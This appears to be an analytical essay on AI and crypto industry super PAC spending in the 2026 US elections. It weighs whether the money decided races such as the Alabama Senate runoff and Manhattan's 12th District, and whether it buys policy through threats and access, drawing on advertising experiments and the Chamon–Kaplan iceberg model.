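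The effects also fade quickly. Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for re-election as governor of Texas let Gerber, Gimpel, Green and colleagues randomise about $2 million of its early television and radio advertising. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) reports that a heavy week of ads raised Perry's support by roughly five points, and that most of the gain had disappeared about a week later. If Alabama was similar, the February ads had little direct effect on votes in May, though they could have helped indirectly, for example by making Moore look like the front-runner and discouraging Marshall's donors. The late ads are more important, and Defend American Jobs reported another $1 million media buy that reached voters by 9 June, a week before the runoff.

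Newer work doesn't support much larger estimates. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments run during the 2016 presidential primaries and general election, in which people saw real ads and then said how they would vote. The average effect on vote choice was about 0.7 points, and it varied little between kinds of ad or viewer. Those were single viewings of ads about very famous people, so a month of ads about Barry Moore could do more.

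*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman, Coppock and colleagues, 2024) examined 146 experiments in which campaigns had tested 617 of their own ads on more than 500,000 people. Some ads worked noticeably better than others, and it was hard to predict which ones would. Testing therefore helps campaigns, especially those that can afford to show the winning ad widely. A super PAC that works in many races at once is well placed to do this. Defend American Jobs paid a polling firm $33,000 for research in June, though its filing doesn't say what the research was for.

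### How many votes the ads would have had to move

For the crypto money to have decided the nomination, Moore must have needed it either to reach the runoff or to win it.

In May, Moore finished almost 15 points ahead of Marshall, who came third. He would have had to lose about ten points to miss the runoff, assuming those votes split evenly between Hudson and Marshall. No study described here finds that television ads have an effect that large, even one lasting only a week, and the crypto group paid for only part of Moore's advertising. He would almost certainly have made the runoff without the group's money.

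Second place was much closer. Hudson beat Marshall by 5,311 votes, or 1.1 percent of those cast. Marshall led early, and in most polls he fell as Moore rose, so it's plausible that voters who moved to Moore because of the ads came disproportionately from Marshall. An effect of two or three points, well within the plausible range for a primary based on the research, could have been enough to eliminate him. This may be the one outcome that crypto money changed. It would be odd to call that buying an election, though, since nobody has suggested that the industry preferred Hudson as an opponent, and it's unclear whether Marshall would have done better against Moore in June.

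The critics' case is strongest in the runoff, but it relies on a poll that was probably wrong. The Alabama Poll had Hudson ahead by ten points on 28 May, while another firm had Moore ahead by nine a week later. Moore won by 11.6 points. If The Alabama Poll was right, Moore gained more than 20 points in under three weeks while Defend American Jobs was spending nearly $5 million. A bad poll is a more likely explanation than the largest advertising effect anyone has recorded, especially as other polling in the race was poor. Just before the May primary, Quantus Insights had Hudson leading Moore by nine points, and Hudson finished almost 14 behind him. Alabama Political Reporter's *Barry Moore wins Alabama Republican Senate runoff* (2026) called Moore the favourite going into the vote.

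To reverse the result, about 18,000 of Moore's voters, roughly one in ten, would have had to choose Hudson instead. That swing of 5.8 points is slightly more than the peak effect in the Texas experiment. Crypto ads might have moved three or four points in the last week. A six-point effect would require assuming that they worked better than almost any ads researchers have measured, and that the Club for Growth's ads would not have made up for their absence.

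The ads could also have worked by getting Moore's supporters to vote again. Turnout fell by more than a third between May and June, and Moore won the runoff with about 15,000 fewer votes than he had received in the primary, while Hudson gained 14,000. A runoff like this depends heavily on who returns to vote, and direct mail, on which Defend American Jobs spent $243,000 in early June, may help bring voters back. But to have decided the race through turnout alone, the ads would have had to bring out about 36,000 people who would otherwise have stayed at home, or one in five of Moore's voters.

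The crypto money probably didn't decide who won, although the case for that is weaker for June than for May. If a similar network spent $12 million on a candidate without Trump's endorsement, in a race with a two-point margin, the same research would suggest that the money did decide the result.

### Paying for a friend in a field of friends

Even if the ads did make Moore the winner, they may have changed very little for crypto. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group that grades politicians, rated Moore, Marshall and Hudson all "strongly supportive", according to Alabama Daily News' *Crypto super PAC pumps $5M into GOP primary to support Moore*.

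Clark, a critic of Moore, had told readers that crypto's influence could bring Alabama large data-processing sites, noise and higher electricity bills, and urged them to vote for Hudson as a man "not backed by crypto billionaires". She was right about his backers. But if the rating was correct, Hudson also supported crypto, so voting for him would not have kept a crypto supporter out of the Senate.

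It also weakens the simplest explanation of what the donors wanted, since nobody needs to spend $12 million to replace one supporter with another. The donors may have thought Moore was a more reliable supporter. He had already voted for the GENIUS Act, which sets rules for stablecoins (tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar), and for the CLARITY Act, which would regulate other digital assets. He had also bought a small amount of bitcoin in 2024. Marshall and Hudson had never served in Congress, so they had no such votes, which are stronger evidence of support than a friendly rating.

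Still, $12 million is a high price for that extra confidence. Gratitude and reputation are other possible motives. After the runoff, Fairshake's spokesman, Geoff Vetter, called Moore's victory the product of "our biggest spend of the cycle" and mentioned in the same sentence that the network had nearly $150 million left. Members of Congress deciding how to vote on crypto could see both numbers, but they could not easily tell that Moore would probably have won anyway.

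## What the AI industry's money won and lost in 2026

Candidates backed by the AI networks won nearly all the early primaries, in which the networks had mostly chosen safe favourites. They lost most of the close races in November, but almost all the losers were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats. The most expensive fight, held between the early primaries and November, was over a House seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores lost to a man who had co-sponsored the AI law Bores backed.

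### The winning streak in the spring

By 9 April, AI industry groups had spent money in more than a dozen primaries, and Shaw found that they had won nearly all of them.

One of the wins was in Texas, where Chris Gober won the nomination for a House seat. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an ad that called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The ad never explicitly mentioned AI. It came closest when it praised Gober's support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China".

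Illinois seems to contradict Shaw's account. *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) reported in March that the two industries had mostly lost there, but most of the money they spent came from crypto. By White's figures, Fairshake spent $12.8 million on failed campaigns against Juliana Stratton and La Shawn Ford, nearly two-thirds of the Illinois total. Leading the Future did better with Melissa Bean, who won her primary after it spent more than $1.1 million on her. But crypto and pro-Israel groups also helped Bean, as Common Dreams pointed out.

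A high win rate is weak evidence that a group's spending worked if it picks candidates who were likely to win anyway. A super PAC might support 20 candidates, 18 of whom have a 95 percent chance of winning without its help and two of whom have an even chance. Even if its ads had no effect, it would win about 18 races, a 90 percent success rate. Another super PAC might support 20 candidates who all have an even chance, and run ads that raise that chance to 60 percent. It would win about 12 races, two more than without the ads, but its success rate would be only 60 percent.

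The real networks behaved more like the first group, at least in their choice of races. White counted 105 contests where AI and crypto groups spent money but the outcome was never in doubt, and only 44 competitive ones. None of the major networks backed an underdog. In Massachusetts, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent more than $700,000 supporting Dan Koh in a House primary that he led by 15 to 20 points. In Georgia, the network and Fairshake both supported Clayton Fuller, who had won the same seat in a special election three months earlier.

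After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. By White's count, which differs by a race or two, most of those wins came in races where Fairshake's candidate was the favourite. It won all 74 of those races and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, or 56 percent, which is about the rate expected from a coin toss.

### The Manhattan primary

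New York's 12th District covers the middle of Manhattan, from 14th Street to the top of Central Park. Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring, and the district is so Democratic that the winner of the party's primary on 23 June would almost certainly take the seat.

Bores, a 35-year-old state legislator who had once worked for Palantir, entered the race in October 2025. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. White writes in *Issue 106* that Bores began with less name recognition than some of his rivals. His rivals included Micah Lasher, a fellow legislator and former aide to Nadler; Jack Schlossberg of the Kennedy family; and George Conway, a well-known critic of President Trump.

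Leading the Future argued about AI policy at first. In an early ad described by Bond and McDaniel, it said laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". But the network also attacked Bores over immigration enforcement, and White wrote shortly before the vote that ads from AI and crypto groups rarely mentioned either technology. Perhaps the patchwork argument didn't persuade Manhattan Democrats because they were choosing among candidates who mostly didn't object to state regulation.

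The network had spent $2.4 million against Bores by early April and $8.15 million by the last days of the campaign. Public First's support for him came later and grew faster. John O'Farrell put it at more than $3 million on 11 June, and White put it at almost $9 million about a week later. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) gives a final figure of about $15 million. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who supports AI regulation, spent another $3.3 million through his own super PAC, You Can Push Back.

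Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote. Bores came second and Schlossberg a distant third. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher addressed the two big AI companies in his victory speech. When it came to protecting children, jobs or the environment, he said, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, though no AI network had attacked him for it.

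Neither company bought the ads itself. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave to Leading the Future as an individual. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not go to elections, according to Sledge. However, a gift that pays for a nonprofit's other work can free up funds for campaigns.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for the race range from $19 million to more than $40 million, mostly because reporters counted different groups and did so at different times.

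| Total | Count by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $19 million | White | AI groups on both sides, days before the vote |
| $19 million | Rogelberg | Groups supporting Bores only |
| $21.3 million | Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First |
| $23 million | Bond and McDaniel | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| $27 million | Rogelberg | $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him |
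| $29 million | Bond and McDaniel | All AI and tech groups |
| Over $40 million | Sataua | All outside money in the race |

The two $19 million figures match only by coincidence, but the other figures are roughly consistent. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million, and subtracting that from the totals for the two networks leaves $13–15 million for Public First. Larsen's money brings support for Bores to $16–18 million, slightly below Rogelberg's figure.

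Most of the gap between $29 million and $40 million is probably Michael Bloomberg's money. The former mayor spent $10 million, presumably through an outside group, to support Lasher, who once worked for him.

The industry spent millions to stop Bores, but about twice as much AI money in this race went to supporting him.

### What each side could claim

Leading the Future's target lost, but the network said very little about it. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Josh Vlasto responded only that the network would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin, of the AI safety group Encode, took this as a sign that the network knew it wasn't responsible for the result. That may be right, but the network also has another reason to say little, because it will soon want Lasher's vote.

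The seat went to Lasher, who supported the law that had made Bores a target. Unless Bores would have been a much more effective legislator, the $8 million did almost nothing to stop Congress from regulating AI. White had told Bond and McDaniel that one junior member was unlikely to have an enormous effect on AI law, and that both networks were largely trying to send a message to other politicians.

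Public First could point out that Bores had started with little name recognition and finished, in Calvin's words, "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress, but its candidate still lost. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the network had wanted to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation. Lasher would probably vote as the network wished, though he was not indebted to it.

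The attack may have lost Bores the election or brought him close to winning it, depending on whether Public First would have supported him anyway. Vlasto said his network had known "from day one" that Anthropic and its allies would spend millions on Bores. If so, Bores would have had that support without the attack, and $8 million of hostile ads could easily have lost him a few thousand votes. But if Public First, which calls itself a "counterforce", came to his defence only because of the attack, then Leading the Future prompted almost twice as much spending for Bores as against him, and brought him a great deal of free publicity.

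The timing slightly supports Public First's account, since most of its money arrived in June, after Leading the Future had already spent about $6 million. This is weak evidence, because campaigns usually spend most heavily just before a vote. The attack also may not explain the result. Rogelberg writes that Lasher was expected to win, and Lasher had Bloomberg's $10 million.

### A quiet autumn

The two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries and only $8.5 million in the general election by late October, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Axios had reported in July that Leading the Future had $31 million in reserve and that the biggest AI spending might lie ahead. Sledge found that 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, which would be about $3 million of the two networks'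 combined total.

Leading the Future accounted for $7.4 million of the general election money by 26 October. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that WIRED later put Leading the Future's final figure at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. The network ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. Leading the Future spent $37.6 million of this, less than the $50 million that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given it. A comparison with The Intercept's figures suggests that Public First spent roughly $22–25 million, more than half of it on one losing candidate. Smaller groups such as Larsen's spent the rest.

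By White's count, $50.2 million of the $79 million benefited Democrats and $28.8 million benefited Republicans. But the Bores race alone accounts for about $26 million of the Democratic share, including the ads against him. In the other races, AI groups spent somewhat more on Republicans, in a bad year for the party.

The networks' donors had also become less enthusiastic. Leading the Future had announced that Brockman and his wife would give it $50 million in all. In June, Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give the second half, and that he felt terrible about the network becoming "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Ten days earlier, OpenAI had published a statement that no outside political group spoke for it. In July, a group of OpenAI employees promised more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, an opposing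 super PAC. Brockman's decision left Leading the Future more dependent on Andreessen and Horowitz, but not short of money.

### The closest races in November

The AI industry's largest spending on a close general election race was in South Carolina, where it backed Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate. Sataua counted $4.8 million from Leading the Future's Republican arm and Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centres. Other counts range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, depending on the date and the groups included. The groups spent part of this money on the Republican runoff, which she won. In October, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reported that pro-AI groups had spent over three times as much on her as on anyone else. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, mocked her as "Data Center Darline" for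 this support and won by 4.4 points.

The table below shows the closest races with money from either network. It combines Sataua's results with those in White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Both sources appeared the morning after the election, so the final vote shares may differ slightly. Some of the spending dates from the primaries.

| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Result |
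|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R), $4.8 million | – | Graham lost, 46.7–51.1 |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (R), $590,000 | – | Flint lost, 45.7–51.5 |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout (R), $509,000 | – | Buckhout lost, 46.8–50.1 |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (D), $260,000 | Scott Singer (R), $857,000 | Moskowitz won, 51.5–46.4 |
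| Nebraska, Senate | – | Pete Ricketts (R), $274,000 | Ricketts won, 50.3–43.7 |
| Alabama, 2nd district | – | Rhett Marques (R), $960,000 | Marques lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | – | Manny Rutinel (D), $600,000 against his opponent | Rutinel won |

Five of the six Republicans lost and both Democrats won, whichever network was helping them. The one Republican who won, Ricketts, was running against an independent. Party alone predicted nearly every result, and knowing which network had backed a candidate would have been little help.

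Florida is the most useful case because the two networks supported opposing candidates there. Moskowitz, whom the light-regulation network supported, won even though Public First spent more than three times as much on the other side. If voters had been punishing candidates for pro-industry money, that money should have hurt him.

Public First nevertheless described the election as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It can fairly claim a success in Colorado, where its side unseated a sitting Republican. But it also spent money supporting Singer and Marques, who lost, and nobody would call their defeats a blow to AI safety.

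Crypto, the other industry that Andreessen Horowitz funds, did worse. By White's count, crypto groups spent $64 million in Ohio to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won. Earlier reports of $40 million probably left out the ads attacking him. Fairshake also backed two House Republicans who lost, Bryan Steil in Wisconsin and Bill Huizenga in Michigan. Its only win in a competitive general election was in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against Ricketts's opponent.

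White's headline finding combines the two industries. Their side lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had a result by the next morning. They spent $74.7 million on the races they lost and $28.3 million on the races they won. This is accurate, but about $64 million of the money spent on losing races went to one race in Ohio. Without it, they spent more on the races they won than on those they lost.

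Crypto groups did better in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent backed winners. That is consistent with the research on advertising in primaries, but it could also be because the network waits for Trump's endorsement before choosing a candidate.

### Whether voters turned against AI

O'Farrell predicted in June that voters would turn against the industry's spending, and in November many people thought voters had. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres had helped Democrats and that groups pushing for faster AI development had struggled to turn money into victories. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen had already told Sledge that AI companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

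Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, although his company's president had supplied much of that money. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) reported the remark on 5 October, a month before the general election, so Altman can't have been describing the November results. OpenAI had also spent the summer distancing itself from Leading the Future, which made the remark easy for him to make.

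AI was unpopular. In March an NBC News poll found that 57 percent of voters thought its risks outweighed its benefits, and by September more than 75 percent of people in a CNN poll had fears and concerns about its growth. On election day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. That result is remarkable, although it overstates how one-sided opinion is nationally, because places probably hold such votes mainly where residents already object.

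By August, candidates of both parties were trying to distance themselves from data centres, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that candidates in both parties were running ads against data centres and that voters were worried about electricity prices, water and jobs.

This is not enough to show that AI money made anyone lose an election. People can dislike something without basing their vote on it. The research firm Blue Rose asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues and found that AI had gained more importance than any other issue but still ranked only 29th. Many voters also didn't know who was paying for the ads. When a June Politico poll cited by White asked which industry was spending the most on the midterms, the most common answer was oil and gas, at 29 percent.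 Voters can't punish a candidate for AI money they haven't heard about, though Andrews made sure that voters in South Carolina had heard about it.

Data centres and AI regulation are also different issues. Leading the Future was set up to get Congress to override state AI laws. Someone who fears that a data centre will raise her electricity bill may have no opinion on that, so votes against data centres are weak evidence of how people would vote on AI regulation.

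AI was already unpopular in March, when the networks were winning almost everywhere, so the timing also does not fit a simple backlash. The bigger change between spring and November was in the races that made headlines, which went from mostly primaries with safe favourites to close contests between the parties.

The Democratic wave explains more of the November losses. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and, for the first time in 16 years, a majority of governorships. As early as September, Republican groups were spending money on seats they should have won almost automatically, according to *PAC Spending Reveals* (Dayen, 2026). Republican donors with no particular interest in AI lost as well. Cameron lists Jeff Yass, whose candidate for governor of Ohio lost by seven points, and the hedge fund manager Paul Singer among the disappointed donors. Democrats also took Senate seats in Texas,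 Iowa, Kansas and Maine, where AI groups had spent less than $1 million per race or nothing. Graham would have been in trouble even if the AI industry had spent nothing on his race.

The wave and the backlash are hard to separate completely, though. Newsweek rated members of Congress on data centres from one for sceptics to five for boosters, and Republicans averaged 3.64 against 1.97 for Democrats. Voters angry about data centres therefore had a reason to vote Democratic, and they may have contributed to the wave, though probably only a little, given how low AI ranked among people's concerns. The issue is most likely to have mattered in South Carolina, because Andrews campaigned on it. To change the result there, it would have had to move about one voter in 45 from Graham to Andrews. This is possible, but nobody has shown that it happened.

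The best evidence of a backlash is that the networks avoided contested races. Sledge's sources thought AI groups had done so because they realised how unpopular the technology had become. That would make sense if a super PAC's support gives the opponent a nickname to use against the candidate. But Leading the Future had other reasons to hold back. A few million dollars matters less in October than in a primary, the polls were bad for Republicans it might have helped, and a donor who expects Democrats to control Congress gains little by attacking them during the campaign. Sledge also suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the aim in safe seats may have been to gain a few allies who could stop regulation, and for that purpose a candidate who is certain to win is the best kind to support.

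## Whether money buys policy without deciding elections

Political money can influence policy even if it never changes who wins. Andreessen Horowitz has well-documented access to the White House, and New York's AI law came out weaker after the firm and others lobbied. Results in Congress have been much poorer. The crypto industry got a law on stablecoins in 2025, but its main bill failed in the Senate in September 2026, and Congress has refused several times to override state AI laws.

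Many critics who talk of "buying" elections mean that winners will be grateful for the money or that other politicians will fear it. The networks' defeats in November don't disprove either claim.

### How one attack can silence many legislators

John O'Farrell's charge of intimidation depends on how other legislators respond when a super PAC attacks a colleague. Each must decide whether taking the same position is worth the risk.

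A simple inequality describes the decision. A legislator stays silent when

p × d × V > G

Here p is the chance that speaking up brings an attack, d is how much an attack would lower her chance of winning, V is how much she values the seat, and G is what she gains by speaking, such as credit with voters or a better chance of passing a law she believes in.

Suppose the seat is worth 100 to her and speaking up is worth 1. She would then speak up only if it lowered her chance of re-election by no more than one percentage point. The other numbers in the table are also invented.

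| Situation | Chance of attack | Fall in chance of winning | Expected cost | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack on anyone so far | 2% | 10 points | 0.2 | Speaks |
| A colleague has lost after a $10 million attack | 20% | 10 points | 2 | Stays silent |
| The same, but a rival network would help defend her | 20% | 4 points | 0.8 | Speaks |
| Attacks no longer seem to work | 20% | 1 point | 0.2 | Speaks |

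Between the first row and the second, she has changed only her guess about what the group will do, while her own district has stayed the same. The attack need not have caused her colleague's defeat, as long as she thinks it might have.

This gives a network a reason to attack candidates who are likely to lose anyway. In Texas, crypto groups spent $6.4 million supporting Christian Menefee and opposing Al Green, a crypto sceptic, according to Duong (2026), a researcher at Americans for Financial Reform. Menefee won, as many observers had expected. The money may not have changed the result, but it may still have worried other sceptics.

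The last two rows show how a threat can weaken. Alex Bores lost in Manhattan, but Public First's support for him suggested to other legislators that they might get help too. Juliana Stratton and Sherrod Brown both won in 2026 despite far larger attacks from crypto groups.

Networks also don't punish every critic. Duong writes that Fairshake seemed ready to defend Representative Dan Goldman of New York, who had voted for the industry's main bill, against Brad Lander, a critic of crypto. Fairshake stayed out, and Goldman lost. A legislator who had watched only that race would think the chance of being punished for criticizing crypto was quite low.

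However, the inequality leaves out the burden of surviving an attack. Even a legislator who is certain to win may have to spend months raising money and answering hostile ads, which makes silence more attractive than it appears in the table.

### The iceberg model

*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models this kind of threat formally to explain why industries seem to get so much from government for such small donations. It gives the example of US sugar producers, for whom federal support was worth about $1 billion in 1998. The industry donated $2.8 million in that two-year election cycle.

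Earlier models treated a donation as a deal between a group and one candidate. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, the group's offer can depend on what both candidates do. Suppose the group gives the stronger candidate $2,000 for her support and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. Refusing would leave her $12,000 worse off relative to her opponent, so she will do as much for the group as she would for a simple $12,000 gift. The weaker candidate gets nothing, but if he refuses, his opponent's $2,000 becomes $10,000, so he behaves as though he had received $8,000. The group obtains $20,000 worth of support, but only the $2,000 gift is visible.

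In the model, a candidate's chance of winning depends on how voters lean, how much they dislike what she has promised the group, and the difference in spending between the two sides. She can therefore make unpopular promises until they lose her as many votes as the threatened spending would. In a close race, the group can threaten both candidates with the most it can spend. Both then give it support worth that amount, and the group pays neither of them.

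In a lopsided race the underdog's promises are worth little, so the group concentrates on the favourite. It gives her an amount M, threatens to give M to her opponent instead if she doesn't cooperate, and gets support worth 2M in return. In the simplest version of the model, the group starts paying once her lead exceeds K/θ, where K measures how unpredictable voters are and θ measures how much more the group cares about the policy than voters do.

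A group can also use the same reserve to threaten many politicians at once. The sugar industry's political action committees had $800,000 left over in 1998. If they could have used all of it against any of the 435 House winners, the threats would have added up to $348 million. Fairshake had nearly $150 million left in June 2026, which could likewise have backed a $10 million threat against every member of Congress.

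But Fairshake could have carried out only 15 of those threats. For the legislator in the table, speaking up is worthwhile if the chance of attack is below 10 percent. If 200 members spoke up and the network picked 15 at random, each would face a 7.5 percent chance, low enough to make speaking up worthwhile. If only 50 did, the chance would be 30 percent, which is too high. So a limited reserve can keep a large group quiet mainly because nobody wants to be among the first to speak.

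Chamon and Kaplan tested their model on House elections from 1984 to 1990. They counted a committee as a special interest, meaning a group that cares about one policy and doesn't mind who wins, if it gave each party between 25 and 75 percent of its money. Leading the Future clearly qualifies by that rule, while crypto groups only just qualify, with 74 percent of their 2026 spending on the Republican side.

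As the model predicts, special interests rarely gave to both candidates in a race. Even in the closest contests, only 7.4 percent of their money was "redundant" in this sense, while standard models predict that nearly all of it would be. They also gave more to easy winners (about $182,000 on average) than to candidates in close races (about $133,000). The AI networks' preference for safe seats in 2026 looks similar.

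This is indirect evidence at best. A group might support easy winners just to get to know people who will be in office. The data come from direct gifts in general elections, which the law capped at $10,000 per candidate, and the model has only one interest group and no primaries. Threats in the model always work, so the group never has to carry one out, but Fairshake and Leading the Future have carried out several. Real politicians evidently doubt or defy such threats, and a group may pay for an expensive attack partly so that its next threat is believed.

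Chamon and Kaplan conclude from their model that the 2010 court rulings that allowed super PACs increased the influence of interest groups. But they also conclude that big groups might end up spending less, because the threat of unlimited spending gets results by itself. If so, the amount a donor spends is a poor guide to that donor's influence.

### Fairshake in 2024

Legislators take the threat seriously because of what Fairshake did in the 2024 elections. David Moore puts its independent expenditures at more than $133 million, a record for an industry-funded group. Duong counts slightly less, spread over 71 congressional races. CNBC's figure of $200 million is probably closer to what the network raised than to what it spent.

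About $10 million of the money went on ads against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California. She came third in the March primary, and only the top two candidates advanced. Another $40.1 million, or 30 percent of the total, went into the Ohio race in which Bernie Moreno unseated Sherrod Brown. Brown chaired the Senate Banking Committee, which handles much of the law on crypto, so he was the sceptic in Congress best placed to block the industry's bills.

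The ads probably didn't cause Porter's defeat, since she finished about 16 points behind the second-place candidate. Ohio is harder to judge. Brown lost by less than four points, so $40 million might have mattered, but he was a Democrat in a state that Donald Trump carried by 11 points.

The network also supported Democrats, including Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, who both won Senate seats. The new Congress that met in January 2025 therefore included senators from both parties whom Fairshake had helped, and many others who had seen Brown lose.

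### One crypto law and one failed bill

President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, on 18 July 2025. CNBC described the law as a result of Fairshake's spending. The bill needed some Democratic votes to pass the Senate.

The Clarity Act mattered much more to the industry. It would have split crypto regulation between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), giving most of it to the CFTC. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that critics saw this as a way to avoid scrutiny, because the CFTC is far smaller. Ryan VanGrack of Coinbase replied that tens of millions of Americans were investing in products without clear oversight, and that even people who hate crypto should want it regulated.

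The House passed a version of the bill in 2025, and the Senate Banking Committee approved it by 15 votes to 9 on 14 May 2026, the day after the Times published its ranking of donors. On 15 September, a motion for the full Senate to take up the bill failed with 49 votes in favour and 50 against, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). The motion needed 60 votes to pass.

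The CLARITY Act had still not passed in mid-November (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). If it doesn't pass before the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire, and supporters will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. Joseph Chalom, who runs the crypto company Sharplink, expects no progress until 2028 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028*).

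The September vote is the best test so far of whether fear of crypto money can get a major bill passed. It came seven weeks before the midterms, and Fairshake had publicized in June how much it had left to spend. Supporters expected at least two Republicans to vote no, so they needed at least nine Democrats to vote yes, but fewer than nine did.

Gratitude for campaign support was no more effective. Many Democrats wanted the bill to deal with President Trump's own crypto businesses first. Gallego, whom Fairshake had helped to elect, wrote a proposal with the Republican Thom Tillis to bar federal elected officials and judges from issuing digital assets and require them to sell related holdings or place those holdings in a blind trust. Five days before the vote, Crypto in America (2026) reported in *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* that the White House hadn't responded.

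The threat may still have affected how some Democrats opposed the bill. By saying she would vote for it once the president couldn't profit from it, a senator could give a popular reason for voting no without declaring herself an enemy of the industry. But opponents also said publicly that the rules were too lenient, which the threat should have stopped them from saying.

The defeat also hurt the industry less than it would have under President Biden, when the SEC pursued crypto companies aggressively. A former adviser to the industry now runs the agency, but the industry failed to get a law that would protect it under the next president.

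### Why the order of events proves little

Crypto companies spent heavily on the 2024 elections, and the GENIUS Act became law in 2025. That timing is weak evidence that they bought the law, because it would probably have passed even if the money hadn't changed any legislator's vote. Fairshake supported candidates who already liked crypto and would have voted for the act anyway. The 2024 elections also brought in Trump, who wanted such a law, and a Senate with more Republicans.

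Barry Moore voted for both crypto bills before Fairshake spent $12 million on his Senate campaign, so that money can't have caused those votes.

The firm's lobbying raises the same problem. According to the Revolving Door Project, Andreessen Horowitz lobbied the Department of Health and Human Services, among others, between 2023 and 2025. In December 2025 an office of the department proposed to stop requiring developers of health software to disclose how they build and test their AI tools. The firm may have influenced the proposal, but the administration was cutting regulation nearly everywhere and needed little persuading.

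Comparing politicians who received money with those who didn't can also hide real influence. If 30 legislators already support a bill and 10 oppose it but could be persuaded, a sensible donor gives only to the 10. If five of them switch, the donor has gained five votes, but only half of the recipients voted for the bill, compared with all 30 legislators who got nothing. Someone looking only at those numbers might conclude that donations reduce support.

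### Donors and meetings

Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing at random which politicians hear about a donation. Kalla and Broockman did this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), with help from CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical.

In the summer of 2013 the group asked 191 House offices, all of one party, to meet with about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. A third of the offices, chosen at random, received an email that called the members "active political donors", and the rest received the same email with "concerned constituents" instead. Neither version said to whom the members had given.

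| Most senior person at the meeting | Described as donors | Described as constituents |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior staff member or above | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Donors were no more likely to get a meeting, but they met more important people. A gap as large as the one in the top row would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. But the counts are small (eight of 64 offices for the donors and three of 127 for the constituents), so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than fivefold.

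The experiment provides almost no evidence about whether the meetings changed policy. Nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and some of them had never answered the email.

In another experiment, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how local governments in five states handled requests for public records and found no advantage for donors. This is only a weak challenge to Kalla and Broockman, because a town clerk answering a records request, unlike a member of Congress, usually has no campaign to pay for.

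If identifying people as donors in an email can get them a meeting with a chief of staff, spending $115.5 million presumably gets better access. Kalla and Broockman suggest that the effect might extend well beyond the politicians who received the money, because others may hope the donor will give to them next or may want to stop the donor from helping their opponents.

### The firm's access to the White House

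Marc Andreessen's seat on the president's science council gives him direct contact with Trump and his closest aides. The Revolving Door Project argues that this lets him lobby them without going through a lobbyist.

The most serious claims concern the December 2025 order against state AI laws. The Revolving Door Project cites Bloomberg's reporting that the firm helped influence the order's contents. A former White House official also told Bloomberg that Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist, had veto power over any AI proposal.

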